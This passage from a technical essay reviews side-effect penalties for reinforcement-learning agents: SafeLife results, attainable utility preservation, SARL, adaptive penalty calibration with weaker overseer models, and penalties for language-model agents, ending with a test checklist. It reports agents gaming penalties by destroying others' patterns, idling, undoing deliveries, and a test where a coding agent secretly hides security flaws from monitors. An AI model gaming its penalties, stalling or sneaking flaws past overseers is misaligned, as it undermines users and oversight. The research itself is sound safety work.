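Wainwright and Eckersley thought λ = 1 was a good compromise, though the agents still did a lot of damage. The threshold rule explains part of the pattern. A red cell is worth one point, so if removing it destroys one green cell, the penalty exceeds the reward once λ passes 1, and the removal score drops sharply between 1.0 and 1.5. A blue cell is worth three points, so the reward for building with the same damage should exceed the penalty until λ reaches 3. The building score fell just as early, which suggests that those agents had trouble learning and weren't simply responding to the balance of rewards and penalties.

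Neighbouring rows are hard to compare closely because the results for each strength come from a single trained agent and the damage varied widely between boards. The first building average of 0.35, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.23.

On boards with spawners, the same penalty made some agents more destructive:

| λ | Building: task | Building: green damage | Building: yellow damage | Removing: task | Removing: steps | Removing: green damage | Removing: yellow damage |
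|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Chance alone produces a yellow damage score of about 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the removal agents scored 0.91. Every new yellow cell counted as a change from the initial state, so the agents could lower their penalty by destroying the yellow patterns, which is interference. At λ = 1.5, the score fell to 0.11, but the agents were hardly doing anything.

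Another fault is that the removal agents took 988 steps at λ = 0.5 instead of 131, though they still earned 70% of their points. Reaching the exit started a new board, where the spawners soon caused a large penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley say that this discouraged the agents from starting new episodes.

In the navigation task, the agent only has to reach the exit, by crossing either fragile green patterns or yellow ones that recover. Agents reached the exit 64.0% of the time without a penalty, 6.7% with λ at 0.1, and 3.4% with λ at 0.2. Damage to green cells rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and then 0.75. Reaching the exit earned only one point, and randomly appearing yellow cells could easily outweigh it. The agents also had no memory and tended to walk in loops in front of obstacles, so the penalty caused only part of the failure.

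These results provide little evidence about changes that an agent undoes. Wainwright and Eckersley reported the damage that remained but not how often agents repaired damage. Also, with γ at 0.97, a late repair offset very little of the penalty after discounting.

### Later SafeLife experiments

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, with one extra reward function instead of many. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and they trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the extra reward. They trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward each action made available. Then the agent trained on the task for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

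The results are relative to an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The last column is for agents with a plain penalty on changed cells instead.

| Task | Side effects, attainable utility | Task reward, attainable utility | Plain cell penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher | low side effects, less reward |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, still less reward |
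| Removing | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The clearest advantage is on boards with spawners, where the penalty doesn't attribute every new yellow cell to the agent. On boards without spawners, the plain penalty matched or beat it on side effects. Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same boards used for training, eight at a time, and side effects tended to rise when agents trained on more boards. When they raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

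The comparison doesn't settle whether a refund helps, because the two penalties differ in both baseline and distance. Turner and colleagues also describe the plain penalty as roughly the distance between the current and initial states, which sounds like a holding penalty, whereas Wainwright and Eckersley describe it in their footnote as a difference in distance.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a finer search over λ. It probably dates from late 2020, since the SafeLife leaderboard opened that October, according to Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page. The search used a combined score:

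$$75 \cdot \text{task} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{steps}}{1000}\right) - 200 \cdot \text{side effects}$$

When building with spawners, every agent in the search scored below 0, which is the score for doing nothing for 1,000 steps and disturbing nothing. When removing with spawners, λ made little difference while it was small. As λ rose above about 0.35, the task score collapsed before side effects fell, so no value gave a good compromise. In navigation, the agents did not learn to cross the yellow patterns and avoid the green ones at any λ, and changing γ had little effect.

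The best λ depends heavily on the board when this formula is applied to the averages from SafeLife 1.0, with green damage as the side effect. For removal without spawners, λ = 1 scores 35.7, compared with 26.3 for no penalty. With spawners, λ = 0.5 scores only 6.8, compared with 22.7 for no penalty. The best value doesn't carry over between training setups either. In the 2019 experiments, agents removing patterns on boards with spawners still earned most of their points at λ = 0.5, well above the value at which performance collapsed in the later search.

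*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) used the cell penalty as a comparison, with λ set to 0.3 for every task. When the task was to remove patterns on changing boards, agents trained with the cell penalty caused very few side effects because they did very little, and they failed the task. SARL instead trains a second agent only to avoid side effects, and penalizes the main agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the second agent's. This method solved the task on those boards, but the strength of its penalty also has to be tuned.

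All these experiments are from 2019 and 2020 and used small networks trained from scratch. A stronger learner might avoid the loops and the early switch to doing nothing. It would probably be at least as likely to destroy yellow cells, since doing so increases its total reward under that penalty.

### Adjusting λ while the agent works

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, choose a tolerable rate of bad outcomes and let λ follow from it. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score for usefulness. A group of weaker models, the overseers, also scores each action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action lies from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty. It then updates λ:

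$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen good outcomes therefore cancel one bad one, which corresponds to one bad outcome in twenty.

Adding up the updates gives a guarantee, because the intermediate values of λ cancel just as the distances do in a difference penalty. The average loss over the first t + 1 actions is

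$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0}{\eta(t+1)}$$

The last term stays small if λ can't grow without limit. For each action, Overman and Bayati divide its advantage in usefulness over the default by its penalty. Once λ is above the largest such ratio, $\bar\lambda$, the agent always takes the default, which they assume to be harmless. So λ never rises above $\bar\lambda + \eta$, and the average loss exceeds α by at most

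$$\frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

If λ starts at 0, $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and η is 0.3, this excess is at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.37 after 3,000.

The test used 300 real software bugs. A coding agent wrote three patches for each bug, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed the patches. With the target rate for deploying flawed patches set at 5%, the system deployed a flawed patch for 5.0% of the bugs and solved 14.3% of them. Always choosing the most minimal patch solved 12.0%, and always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0% but deployed flawed patches 55.0% of the time. At this target, the method therefore gave up most of the gain from the thorough patches.

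Overman and Bayati also compared a fixed λ with an adjusted one in a grid world where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, the agent with a fixed λ of 0.2 did more harm than the agent with an adjusted λ (88 against 61). In winter it did less harm (19 against 55), but it also visited fewer cells (19 against 36). They regard the adjusted agent's extra winter harm as the right trade-off, though a designer who cares about the total number of animals harmed may disagree.

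Their penalty compares each action with a default and never cancels an earlier penalty. To use the same update with a difference penalty, a designer could treat each episode as one round and adjust λ between episodes. The robot would have to learn how to behave at each λ, since the penalty affects its training as well as its final choice of action. The loss also has to come from a separate check. If the designer counted an episode as bad whenever the final distance was above 0, the update would raise λ after every delivery until the robot started carrying the parcel back. Those episodes would then count as successes.

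The guarantee covers the long-run rate of bad outcomes, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. For example, if the target allows bad outcomes on 5% of errands, a robot could burn the house down on one errand in a thousand and still meet it.

### Penalties for language-model agents

No one seems to have trained language-model agents with difference penalties on distance from a baseline. The closest methods penalize particular actions or observations.

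*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives an agent a reward for the outcome, a penalty whenever it breaks a checkable rule, and a credit when it meets an outstanding requirement, such as checking a precondition before acting. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this cut rule violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The agents solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents. With the penalty, they took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so they weren't avoiding violations by doing nothing. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, success fell to zero in every run.

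The agent earns the credit for taking a precaution, not for undoing damage, so the credit isn't a refund. Their finding that a credit can reinforce only what the agent tries should still apply to refunds. They started training with a few scripted examples of good behaviour. A designer using a difference penalty could likewise include runs in which the robot shuts the door.

A penalty for repetition can offset the refund an agent gets for undoing a side effect. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a penalty whenever a new observation matches one from earlier in the episode. This steers it away from actions that keep returning the same error message. But an agent that changes a file, restores it and reads it again also repeats an observation. If a designer combined the two penalties, the refund would have to outweigh both the effort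 of the repair and the repetition penalty to make restoring the file worthwhile.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says a software agent's action needs insurance cover if it changes an outside system compared with a no-op and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself. This exempts changes the agent could reverse this way, even if it never does. For example, an agent that grants someone access to a folder and could revoke it at once would owe nothing for leaving the access in place.

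*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. Some change nothing, some can be reversed exactly, usually at little cost, some can only be compensated for at a real cost, and some can be neither reversed nor compensated for. A designer needs these costs to apply the threshold rule. For instance, if deleting a mistaken calendar entry costs the agent 0.2, λ times the weight of that entry has to exceed 0.2.

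### A list of tests

SafeLife's problems became visible because Wainwright and Eckersley recorded the task score, the number of steps and the damage separately, and measured the damage differently in testing than in training. The same precautions help with the robot. Running every test on an agent trained without a penalty helps as well, because a fault that appears only with the penalty is probably caused by it. Several training runs per setting will show which differences are due to chance.

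- The errand. The robot has a clear path to the parcel. If it stands still, λ is too high or rose too quickly during training. This test comes first because a robot that does nothing passes most of the others.
- The door. The designer varies how many extra steps it takes to shut the door. The robot should shut it whenever λ times the door's weight exceeds the cost of those steps. Leaving it open in those cases is a fault, and so is opening and closing it repeatedly, which suggests that the refund is larger than the charge.
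- The vase. The designer varies how many steps the shortcut saves. The robot fails if it breaks the vase when the penalty exceeds the saving, or if it breaks the vase and puts a copy in its place.
- Other people's changes. The owner eats lunch or moves a chair while the robot works. Hiding the plate or putting the chair back is interference. The Sushi world of Krakovna and colleagues is a ready-made version of this test, and SafeLife's yellow patterns are a harder one.
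- The parcel. The robot can keep acting after it has delivered the parcel. Carrying it away again is a fault, and their Vase world tests for the same behaviour.
- Stalling. The robot has to switch itself off to end the episode, and some episodes begin with the vase already broken. Idle steps after the delivery are a fault, especially if they become more common when the vase is broken.
- The time limit. The designer trains the robot again with limits of 30, 60 and 120 steps, all long enough to finish the errand and shut the door, and changes nothing else. If the robot spares the vase or shuts the door under one limit but not under another, the penalty depends on when the episode stops, and the designer should check the discounting and the treatment of the last state.
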